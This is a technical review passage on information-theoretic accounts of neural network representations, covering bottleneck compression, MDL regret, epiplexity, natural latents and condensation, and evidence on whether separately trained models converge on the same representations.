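Increasing the weight does not change how much information either neuron keeps about its input. The exact tanh output determines the input at both weights, and the ReLU neuron loses the size of negative inputs at both. The tanh neuron seems to compress because the larger weight pushes 98% of its outputs into the two outermost bins, while the ReLU neuron seems to gain information because its outputs spread over more bins.

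Goldfeld and colleagues traced measured compression to clustering. As training proceeds, inputs from the same class produce activations that lie closer together, so they fill fewer bins. If the 4,096 patterns ended up in two equal clusters, each inside its own bin, the measured information would fall from 12 bits to 1. Neural collapse is an extreme case of this clustering. Clustering is a real change in the geometry of the activations and may well be useful, but the small differences inside a cluster remain, and a later layer could amplify them.

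### Two repairs

Even if $I(X;T)$ were easy to measure, a low value would not guarantee good performance on new data. An encoder, the part of a network that turns inputs into representations, could memorise the labels of a two-class training set, then output the stored label for each training image and 0 for any other image. Its representation would contain at most one bit, so it would look very compressed, but the encoder would have learned nothing general. The memorised labels would be stored in its weights, which $I(X;T)$ does not measure.

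Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) therefore added a second term, the information the encoder contains about its training set. Yang and colleagues credit them with the first rigorous generalisation bound based on the bottleneck. The new term deals with memorisation, but the bound still contains the information between input and representation, which can still be infinite. As an upper bound, it guarantees a small gap between training and test error when both terms are low, but it doesn't imply that trained networks have low values or need them to generalise.

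Westphal and colleagues change what counts as complexity. Their measure looks at the $N$ input features one at a time:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(I(X^{-i};Q)+I(X^{i};Q)\Big).$$

Here $X^i$ is one feature, $X^{-i}$ is all the other features, and $Q$ combines the network's output with the label in a way that emphasises correct predictions. The measure is low when the answer depends on all the features together, a property called synergy. For a perfect predictor, with $Q$ taken to equal the label $Y$, the measure is half a bit in the three-bit example above. It would be zero for the parity of the three bits, which no smaller group of bits reveals.

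With binned estimates, this measure showed compression for all five activation functions that Westphal and colleagues tried, including ReLU, whereas the original measure showed it only for tanh. But the formula doesn't include the hidden layer $T$, so in the three-bit example the measure equals half a bit whether the hidden layer keeps one bit or all three. It may capture something useful about the function a network computes, but it can't show that hidden layers discard information.

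Estimation remains a problem too. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can still be infinite or undefined for continuous targets. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced each of 5,000 images to 50 numbers and sorted each number into one of 30 bins. There are so many possible combinations of bins that almost every image probably has its own. If so, the combination identifies the image, and the estimate of $I(X^{-i};Q)$ is as high as it can be. With two other estimators, they found no interpretable pattern in these networks.

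### Compressing the data instead of the input

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, applies compression to a different object. Marty and colleagues used it to predict when a network would give up a shortcut. In symbols, it prefers the model that minimises

$$L(\theta)-\log_2 Q_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the model's parameters, and the other term is the number needed to encode the labels $y$ given the model.

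Compressing a model's description is different from compressing its representation of the input. A layer that copies its input has a very short description but keeps all the information in $X$. The memorising encoder has a one-bit representation, but describing it requires a long list of images and labels. Yang and colleagues show that the two kinds of compression are still related, because the length of a code for the weights is an upper bound on the encoder term that Kawaguchi and colleagues added.

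Counting the bits needed to store every weight separately would greatly overstate $L(\theta)$ for a large network. A prequential code avoids this by sending the labels in blocks. The sender and receiver already share the images, the architecture and the training procedure. The sender encodes each block using a network trained on the earlier blocks, and the receiver decodes it and trains an identical copy. A label to which the network gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. At the end, the receiver has both the labels and the trained network. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels with the final network from the total sent leaves the regret, which roughly measures the number of bits needed to describe the model.

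Suppose 50,000 labels fall into ten classes. If the labels are random, earlier ones don't help to predict later ones, so encoding each takes about 3.3 bits and the total is 166,000. A large enough network can still memorise them all. Once trained, it needs close to zero bits to encode them, so the regret is close to 166,000 bits. If the labels are learnable, encoding them might take 3.3 bits each for the first 1,000, 1 bit each for the next 9,000 and 0.3 bits each for the rest. The regret is then about 24,000 bits. Both networks could have a million weights, which would take 16 million bits per network to store at ordinary precision.

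Yang and colleagues tested whether regret predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. They trained 540 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and regularisation. For comparison, they took figures for several bottleneck measures from Kawaguchi and colleagues' experiments with the same settings:

| Measure | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in error |
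|---|---|---|
| $I(X;T)$, average over layers | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| $I(X;T)$, lowest layer value | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Encoder term plus $I(X;T\mid Y)$, lowest layer value | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The average of $I(X;T)$ ranks the networks better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss. The regret also tracked the gap closely in 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, apart from three that had barely learned the task.

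These correlations are impressive, but they arise partly from how regret is calculated. The network predicts each block before training on it, so the prequential code adds up losses on unseen examples. Subtracting the final training loss gives something close to the generalisation gap, averaged over smaller training sets. Regret is therefore a practical way to estimate the gap without a test set, but its correlation with the gap is weaker evidence that short descriptions *cause* good generalisation.

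The theory doesn't close this gap in the argument, so the evidence comes from the correlations. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, regret is at least as large as a description length for the trained weights, under a condition that they can't check directly for real networks. They then derive a bound on test error, but for deterministic training the stated bound allows any test error, even 100%. If a network makes no mistakes on $m$ training examples and gets all $n$ test examples wrong, the chance that a random split of the data would put every mistake in the test set is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. The bound rules out only outcomes with a probability lower than this number multiplied by further factors below one, so it allows this outcome.

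### Information for a learner with limited computing power

Mutual information takes no account of how hard information is to use. An encrypted photograph contains as much information as the original, but a network without the key can't recognise anything in it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, address this by adding a time limit to MDL. Among programs $P$ that can evaluate and sample data within the limit, they choose the one that minimises

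$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. They call this length the data's epiplexity, meaning the structure a limited learner can extract. The remaining term is time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to that learner.

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string whose ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, the string looks almost entirely random to a learner limited to polynomial time and gives it almost no structure to learn.

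They also tested transformers on cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells that each update based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. Eight bits specify any such update rule. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. They quickly learned to do this perfectly under rule 15 but made no progress under rule 30. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide. Under this rule, the loss kept falling slowly and the estimated epiplexity was much higher.

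With unlimited computing power, the shortest description of rule 54's behaviour is the rule itself. A learner with limited computing power may do better with coarse variables, such as the types of moving pattern and what happens when they meet. In a further experiment, increasing the computing power at first led models that predicted the final row directly to acquire more structure. Beyond a threshold, a model that worked through the intermediate rows gave a much shorter description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Coarse variables can therefore be worth having because they save computation, even if they take more bits to describe than the microscopic rule.

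Finzi and colleagues estimated that text had more epiplexity than chess games, and that small photographs had the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs appeared random, and most of this was unpredictable pixel detail. Models that saw a chess game's final position before its moves had a higher loss but learned more structure than models that saw the moves first. After further training, the models that saw the position first judged which side was ahead more accurately and solved puzzles about equally well. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with a particular task. Their two methods often give estimates of epiplexity that differ severalfold, but they usually rank datasets similarly.

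### Why would training find the bottleneck?

The bottleneck explains which features a good representation should keep for a given target, but not why gradient descent would find such a representation. In the three-bit example, a network whose hidden layer keeps only the first bit can give exactly the same outputs as one that keeps all three. Their bottleneck scores are −1 and +1, but gradient descent follows the loss, which is the same for both.

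Whether the other two bits fade depends on how the network is trained. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, the connections for these bits stay weak because the bits don't help predict the target, so the hidden layer represents them only faintly. In lazy training, the hidden layer keeps its initial random mixture of all three bits, and the network can still learn the answer.

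Engineers can also build a bottleneck into the architecture. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained networks to predict ten-dimensional signals generated by three-dimensional systems. A fixed recurrent network fed into a narrow trained layer, followed by a linear readout. This network could predict rotated versions of the training signals and signals from systems it had never seen, while a version without the narrow layer fitted the training data but failed on both.

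This shows that the added layer helped, but not that compression was the reason. Only the added layer and the readout learned, so removing the layer also removed the network's ability to learn features. The layer worked best with ten neurons, the same as the number of dimensions in the signal, but its activity occupied only about three dimensions.

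## When must two learners share an abstraction?

Two models can make exactly the same predictions using different internal variables. If nothing limits the choice of variables, a coarse description that suits one network may not fit another, and people may not be able to understand either. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that the structure of the world limits this choice. His proposal concerns latents, the unobserved variables a model uses to explain its data. It is closest to the claim about representations among the four kinds of "few".

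### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post in which Wentworth set out to check the idea, combines three claims:

- Parts of the world that are far apart share only low-dimensional information.
- Many different kinds of learner will come to use roughly this information.
- Human concepts are largely summaries of this kind.

When you cross a road, an approaching car's speed and direction matter to you, but the positions of the molecules in its engine don't. The hypothesis is that most systems are like this, and that other minds would also track the car's speed and direction.

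Each claim could fail on its own. Learners might converge on summaries that people have no words for. Some human concepts fit the third claim badly. You can estimate a car's speed from any of its parts, but you can't recover the number three from any one of three apples. If all three claims hold, advanced AI systems should learn concepts that people recognise, which would make it much easier to specify what those systems should do.

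### Information at a distance

Wentworth's argument for the first claim, in *The Telephone Theorem*, starts from the game in which each player whispers a message to the next. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_n$ the version that the $n$-th player hears. Each player hears only the one before, so the mutual information $I(M_0;M_n)$ can never rise along the chain. It can't fall below zero either, so it approaches a limit, and from some point on each step loses almost nothing. If a step loses nothing at all, both versions must give the same probabilities for the original:

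$$P(M_0\mid M_n)=P(M_0\mid M_{n+1}).$$

The left side depends only on $M_n$ and the right side only on $M_{n+1}$. So some function of one message always equals some function of the next, and this deterministic constraint carries all the information that survives.

Suppose the message is "fish" or "dish", followed by some number of claps. Each player gets the word wrong 10% of the time but always repeats the right number of claps. The word starts with one bit of information. Only 0.53 bits remain after one step and 0.008 after ten, while the number of claps is preserved. In a sealed box of gas, snapshots at successive times correspond to the messages. Collisions scramble the molecular details, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same.

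The constraint only has to become exact in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, throws away the original, cuts two copies of each copy, and so on. If each cut has an independent error of about 1 mm, a typical string after 16 rounds is off by 4 mm. But the average of all 65,536 strings is off by just under 1 mm, and further rounds hardly change it.

The surviving information may still be high-dimensional, as when a library copies its books perfectly and passes on every letter. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made this objection in a 2023 critique of Wentworth's programme. Wentworth accepted it and said that he had relied on intuitions from physics. The critics also objected to the infinite limit, because most useful concepts belong to intermediate distances. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters across a workshop, but noise would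 wipe out information about it long before it reached another galaxy. A commenter on the original post called the mathematics "pretty tautological", because $P(M_0\mid M_n)$ is by definition everything that $M_n$ reveals about $M_0$. Finding the conserved quantities in a particular system is the difficult part, and the theorem gives no general method for it.

### Natural latents

A later theorem applies directly to two learners and doesn't need the infinite limit. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a latent variable that fully explains the dependence between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

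The answer depends on two properties. A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once you know its value:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

A latent $R$ is *redundant* if each part alone determines it:

$$R=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent has both properties.

Any mediator determines any redundant latent. Once the value of $\Lambda$ is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both always equal $R$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So $R$ is constant once $\Lambda$ is fixed, which means that $R$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

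If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and since Bob's latent mediates, his is guaranteed to determine hers. Conversely, if Alice has this guarantee, her latent must be natural. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once $X_1$ is fixed it can't vary with $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too. It is therefore redundant, and it mediates by assumption, so it is natural. If both learners use natural latents, each latent determines the other, and the two differ only in their labels.

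Temperature is the standard example. Take two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the states of all their molecules. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk, so temperature is approximately redundant. Once you know the temperature, knowing $X_1$ barely helps you predict $X_2$, so temperature also approximately mediates between them. Suppose Bob has no notion of temperature and uses the state of every molecule in one chunk as his latent. He has enough information to calculate the temperature, but the theorem doesn't imply that he ever will.

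### How approximation works

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors, measured in bits. In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The median is approximately redundant because both batches usually have the same median.

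They disagree mainly when the bias is close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is uncertain for about 6% of possible biases, by up to one bit. This suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, so it guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is loose but still useful.

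Neither the median nor the bias is an exact natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median can hold only one, so it doesn't mediate between them. The bias does mediate, but estimates of it from the two batches differ in the later decimal places. Rounding the bias makes it more redundant but leaves some dependence between the batches unexplained.

### When the guarantee fails

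Some distributions have no natural latent. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin flip, and let $X_2$ match it 90% of the time. All four combinations of heads and tails are possible, so two functions $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ always agree only if both are constant. Conditioning on a constant leaves the coins correlated, so a constant can't mediate between them.

Approximation doesn't help much here. Using $X_1$ as the latent gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, and using a constant gives a mediation error of 0.53 bits. Both are large for one-bit variables. If Alice used $X_1$ and Bob used $X_2$, they would agree on every prediction, but their latents would differ 10% of the time.

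The information bottleneck has the same ambiguity. The coarsest quantity computed from $X_1$ that fully predicts $X_2$ is $X_1$ itself, while predicting $X_1$ from $X_2$ gives $X_2$. A natural latent exists exactly when the two directions yield the same quantity.

Repetition can restore it. Suppose a hidden coin flip has many noisy records, each correct 90% of the time, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are batches of 25 records. The majority in each batch then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about the flip. Natural latents are therefore most likely where the same fact is recorded many times.

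The learners must also agree on how to divide up what they observe. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, so the bias isn't redundant across individual rolls, but it is approximately redundant across two batches of 500 rolls. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave a more troubling example. If two particles tend to be on the same side of a line, their positions share information. But the same pair can be described by its centre of mass and separation, which may share no information.

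Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favours dividing the world into regions of space and time. Relabelling the contents of one region then does not change the theory. The critics were only partly convinced, since physicists often find the centre of mass a reasonable variable. Locality seems a good answer for gases, but it is less clear how to divide a legal argument or a computer program.

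The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the two learners' predictions agree exactly. Its error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for differences in predictions. Two networks with the same average loss can still produce different outputs on many inputs. If Bob's model allows the two chunks of gas to have different temperatures, Alice's latent is not redundant in his model, so her guarantee no longer holds.

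### Processes that predict themselves

Natural latents need not involve time. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) begin by asking when a coarse process depends only on itself. They compare such a process to software. When a computer runs the command $c=a+b$, the new value of $c$ depends on $a$ and $b$ but not on the spins of the electrons in the computer's transistors.

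Let $X_t$ be the detailed state of a system at time $t$, and let $Z_t=f(X_t)$ be a coarse version of it. Computational mechanics, a framework for studying random processes, groups histories of $Z$ that lead to the same probabilities for its future, much as the observer in the first section did with her measurements. Rosas and colleagues also group the detailed histories of $X$ by what they imply for the future of $Z$. They show that this is the coarsest grouping of detailed histories that keeps all their power to predict $Z$. The coarse process is informationally closed if the extra detail gives no advantage:

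$$I(X_{\le t};\,Z_{>t})=I(Z_{\le t};\,Z_{>t}).$$

A coarse description is causally closed if setting the coarse variables is enough to control the coarse outcomes. The review *Emergence* (2025) reports that Rosas and colleagues proved this equivalent to informational closure, which means that knowing the detailed state wouldn't improve predictions of the coarse future. Both conditions are stricter than a third, computational closure. If histories are grouped by the futures they predict, computational closure roughly requires that merging the detailed process's groups can produce the coarse process's groups. Rosas and colleagues caution that such groupings reliably reveal the effects of interventions only when the observer sees the whole system, because otherwise an unseen cause could produce the pattern.

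Suppose a token on a clock face moves one hour forwards or backwards at each step, depending on a coin flip. Whether the hour is odd or even is informationally closed, because it simply alternates. The remainder when you divide the hour by 3 is closed too, because it moves up or down by one (with 0 following 2) with equal probability, whatever the exact hour. So is the remainder when you divide by 4. But whether the token is in hours 1 to 6 or 7 to 12 isn't closed, because a token at 6 may cross on the next step while one at 3 can't, and you can't always work out where the token is from the record of past crossings.

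One learner could track a number's remainder after dividing by 3, and another its remainder after dividing by 4. Each remainder would be enough to predict its own future values, but neither learner could work out the other's remainder from its own. Closure therefore doesn't guarantee a shared abstraction. Rosas and colleagues arrange the computationally closed levels in a lattice, a hierarchy in which some levels are coarser versions of others and some are not comparable.

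The natural-latent conditions are more selective here. After 100 steps, the token's starting and final hours are both odd or both even, but are otherwise almost independent. Parity is therefore an approximate natural latent between the two times, but neither remainder is. Wentworth and Lorell expect the same result in any system where one component persists while the rest mixes thoroughly.

Neither closure nor naturalness implies the other. A switch that flips with probability 10% at every step, regardless of anything else, is closed, because its current state predicts its future as well as any more detailed description could. But its states at two successive steps behave like the noisy coins above, so no natural latent connects them. Now suppose two screens show the same digit at each step, taken from a hidden list of random digits, and are otherwise independent. The digit is a natural latent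 between the screens, but it isn't closed, because the hidden list determines the next digit and the earlier digits don't help predict it.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is about how to organise information when you don't yet know which part you will need. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, contrasts it with Shannon's information theory, which deals with encoding everything. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, ordinary compression mixes all the information together, while condensation sorts it so that you can answer a typical question using only a small part of it.

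*Elementary Condensation* explains the theory as a way of filing concepts. Each concept has a scope, the set of observations that it is about. The concepts whose scope includes an observation must together be enough to rebuild it. To answer a question about a set $S$ of observations, you read every concept whose scope overlaps $S$. If $\Lambda_T$ is the concept with scope $T$, the cost in bits is

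$$\sum_{T\cap S\ne\varnothing}H(\Lambda_T\mid\text{concepts with broader scope})\;\ge\;H(X_S).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and "broader" means that the scope contains all of $T$ and more. The right-hand side is the information in the observations, so the left-hand side can't be smaller for any filing system. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every $S$ at once.

Suppose three words share a topic, either animals or vehicles, and each word is one of four from that topic, chosen independently. The topic takes one bit and each choice takes two:

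| Filing system | Bits read for word 2 | For words 2 and 3 | For all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, plus each choice separately | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| One code for everything | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Word 1 in full, then the other choices given its topic | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Theoretical minimum | 3 | 5 | 7 |

All three systems compress the full set equally well, but only the one that stores the topic separately is a perfect condensation. The topic is also a natural latent, since you can infer it from any word and the words are independent once you know it. Any natural latent over a set of observations gives a condensation of them, with one shared concept and a separate remainder for each observation.

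The two theories differ when words share information at several levels. Suppose the first two words also share a subtopic, such as farm animals, while the third word's subtopic is independent of theirs. No natural latent covers all three words, because a mediator has to include the shared subtopic and the third word doesn't reveal it. There is still a perfect condensation, which assigns the topic to all three words and the subtopic to the first two.

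Eisenstat's guarantee of agreement is correspondingly weaker for each individual concept. If two learners both have perfect condensations, a concept in one is a function of the concept with the same scope in the other and all the broader concepts above it. For example, Alice might record the subtopic as 0 for farm animals and for land vehicles, while Bob uses 0 for farm animals and for aircraft. Alice's digit then determines Bob's only once the topic is known.

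Perfect condensations are rare as well, because each observation within a concept's scope must determine that concept by itself. The pair of noisy coins, for example, has no perfect condensation. Eisenstat also has a theorem for imperfect condensations, which allows for information that leaks into neighbouring concepts.

### From ideal models to trained networks

These theorems are about ideal models with exact probability distributions, and none of them involves training. To apply them to a network, you first have to decide what counts as its latent. If you choose the activations of a layer, the guarantee can hold trivially, because even an untrained network preserves every redundant variable in its input if it is wide enough to preserve the input itself. For example, if the input is the positions and velocities of the molecules in a gas, the activations determine the gas's temperature just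 as the input does.

Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a general form of this problem. One quantity can be a function of another and still be hard to compute from it, as with the encrypted photograph in the previous section. Wentworth agreed that his theory had not covered how learners encode abstractions, and said he was working on it. The 2025 theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it is also purely about information.

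We still lack a reason why training would make the shared variable explicit. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, and ordinary training doesn't directly penalise a layer for keeping extra information.

To get evidence from networks, researchers would have to choose two parts of real data, such as the two halves of a document, and show that some candidate latent has small mediation and redundancy errors. They would then have to find that latent in separately trained networks, in a form that later layers can use, and intervene on it to check that the networks do use it. In 2023 the critics found it worrying that Wentworth's programme had produced no major experiments almost two years after he announced plans to test the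 hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that he cared more about finding the right theory quickly than about producing defensible proof.

A network may fail to learn even an exact natural latent. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are strings of random bits, constrained only so that both contain an odd number of 1s or both contain an even number. This shared parity is an exact natural latent, because it can be computed from either string and the strings are independent given the parity. But gradient descent can take an impractically long time to learn a parity over many bits. A network that hasn't learned it will treat the strings as unrelated, and so won't share the abstraction with a network that has. This is consistent with the theorem, because the two networks make different predictions.

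## Do separately trained networks converge on the same representations?

The natural-latent theorem concerns ideal learners whose predictions agree exactly. Researchers have to check trained networks for agreement directly, by giving the same inputs to separately trained networks and comparing their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training objectives, and even different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In the analogy, the shadows are data such as photographs and texts.

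Researchers compare two networks by how each arranges the same set of inputs, using the dot product of two inputs' representations as a kernel. They don't compare individual coordinates because the networks' layers may have different widths, and because rotating a layer's activations can change every coordinate without changing any distance.

### The hypothesis and its evidence

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1. This is far above the score of about 0.01 for unrelated representations, but it means that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues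 leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

They suggest three causes of convergence: fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, and a bias towards simple functions narrows the choice further. The experiment can't separate these causes, because capability, width and depth tend to rise together within model families.

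Their mathematical argument covers an idealised world of discrete events. A contrastive learner trains to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. For the learners they consider, the best representation makes the dot product of two observations equal, up to a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ each make up 10% of observations and form 4% of nearby pairs, instead of the 1% expected by chance, their pointwise mutual information is $\log 4\approx1.4$. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions have the same probabilities, so both learners arrive at the same kernel. Real data break this assumption, since many photographs fit the caption "a dog", and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph.

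### Two measures and five points

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the similarities at once. Let $K$ and $K'$ be the matrices of dot products that two networks give for the same $n$ inputs. After subtracting row and column averages to get $\bar K$ and $\bar K'$, CKA treats the matrices as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K,\bar K'\rangle}{\|\bar K\|\,\|\bar K'\|}.$$

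It equals 1 when the two arrangements have the same shape, apart from rotation and overall size. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the measure in the Wikipedia experiment, uses only the sets $N_k(i)$ and $N'_k(i)$ of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)\big|.$$

Suppose two networks place five inputs on a line as follows:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
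|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 24 |

In both networks, a and b are each other's nearest neighbours, as are c and d, and e is nearest to d, so the overlap for $k=1$ is perfect. But network A puts c with e, while network B puts it with a and b. For representations on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the positions, which is only 0.38 here. The overlap also depends on $k$, and drops to 0.8 for $k=2$ because the second-nearest neighbour of both c and d is e in network A and b in network B.

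### Correcting for chance

Unrelated representations don't have a CKA of zero. If you shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{PR\cdot PR'}}{n-1},$$

where $PR$ and $PR'$ are the participation ratios of $\bar K$ and $\bar K'$. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.10 if both ratios are 100 and 0.39 if both are 400. A larger network can therefore look more similar to others just because its representations have more dimensions. The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$ at any width. Depth adds another bias, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more chances to score well by luck.

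Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing many times and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. If $c$ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, a raw score $s$ becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how near they are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

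But neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a global measure that ignores distances. The measure links all the inputs in each network into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point, and counts the links that two networks share. In the five-point example, both trees run a–b–c–d–e, although the link from b to c is 19 long in network A and 2 in network B. Across the 204 pairs, tree overlap generally rose with model size even after calibration, so You and colleagues argue that global relations converge too.

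They then weighted each shared link or neighbour by how closely the two networks agreed on its length:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log(\text{ratio of the two lengths})|}{\tau}\right).$$

| $\tau$ | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained | Weight if lengths differ by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 6% | 0.00007 |

The fall to 6% is weak evidence by itself because the strictest test in the table gives almost no credit when there is a 10% mismatch, as the last column shows. The increase with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is stronger evidence.

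The tree captures less global structure than it appears to, because a minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, as Shi, Han and colleagues point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). These nearest-neighbour links make up three of the four links in the five-point example, and about 88% of the links that real vision and language models shared. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these links increases with model size.

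### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also question the loss of the CKA trend. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families, using the best pair of layers:

| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend can reverse after calibration even if similarity really grows. Suppose a small model has a best raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger model has a score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20. After calibration they score 0.22 and 0.19. The threshold follows the layers with the highest effective dimension, which may not be the layers that match best. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four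 families. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

Their own trends should also be read with caution. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for statistical significance. The trends can also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to unit length. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Because a routine choice can reverse even the trend that survived calibration, a rising curve for one model family is poor evidence for a law about all networks.

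### Agreement at a finer scale

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item in a vision model and a language model, and found that their overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million items. In a collection of 1,024 assorted images, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other vehicle. In a larger collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of models that both handled images, or both handled text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language was stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection.

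Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in the score to the change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a denser collection. The representations still have not fully converged, since identical ones would score 1 at every scale.

Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models using ImageNet photographs with detailed captions. They ranked all pairs of images by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.75 when they kept only the top three eigenmodes of each representation and 0.55 when they kept them all. Models of the same kind agreed on the fine structure, so the lower modes weren't noise. Longer captions helped, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions probably doesn't fully explain the lower correlation.

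They also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. Alignment with vision models levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rose. The trend partly continued on the older benchmarks of text prediction and common sense.

### What causes the agreement?

Shi and colleagues compared several kinds of model pair on collections of 256 to 16,384 images. From their fitted slopes, a tenfold larger collection reduces the overlap of ten neighbours by about:

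- 2% for Pythia models that differ only in their random seed;
- 38% for pairs of vision models;
- 73% for a vision model and a language model;
- 90% for unrelated representations.

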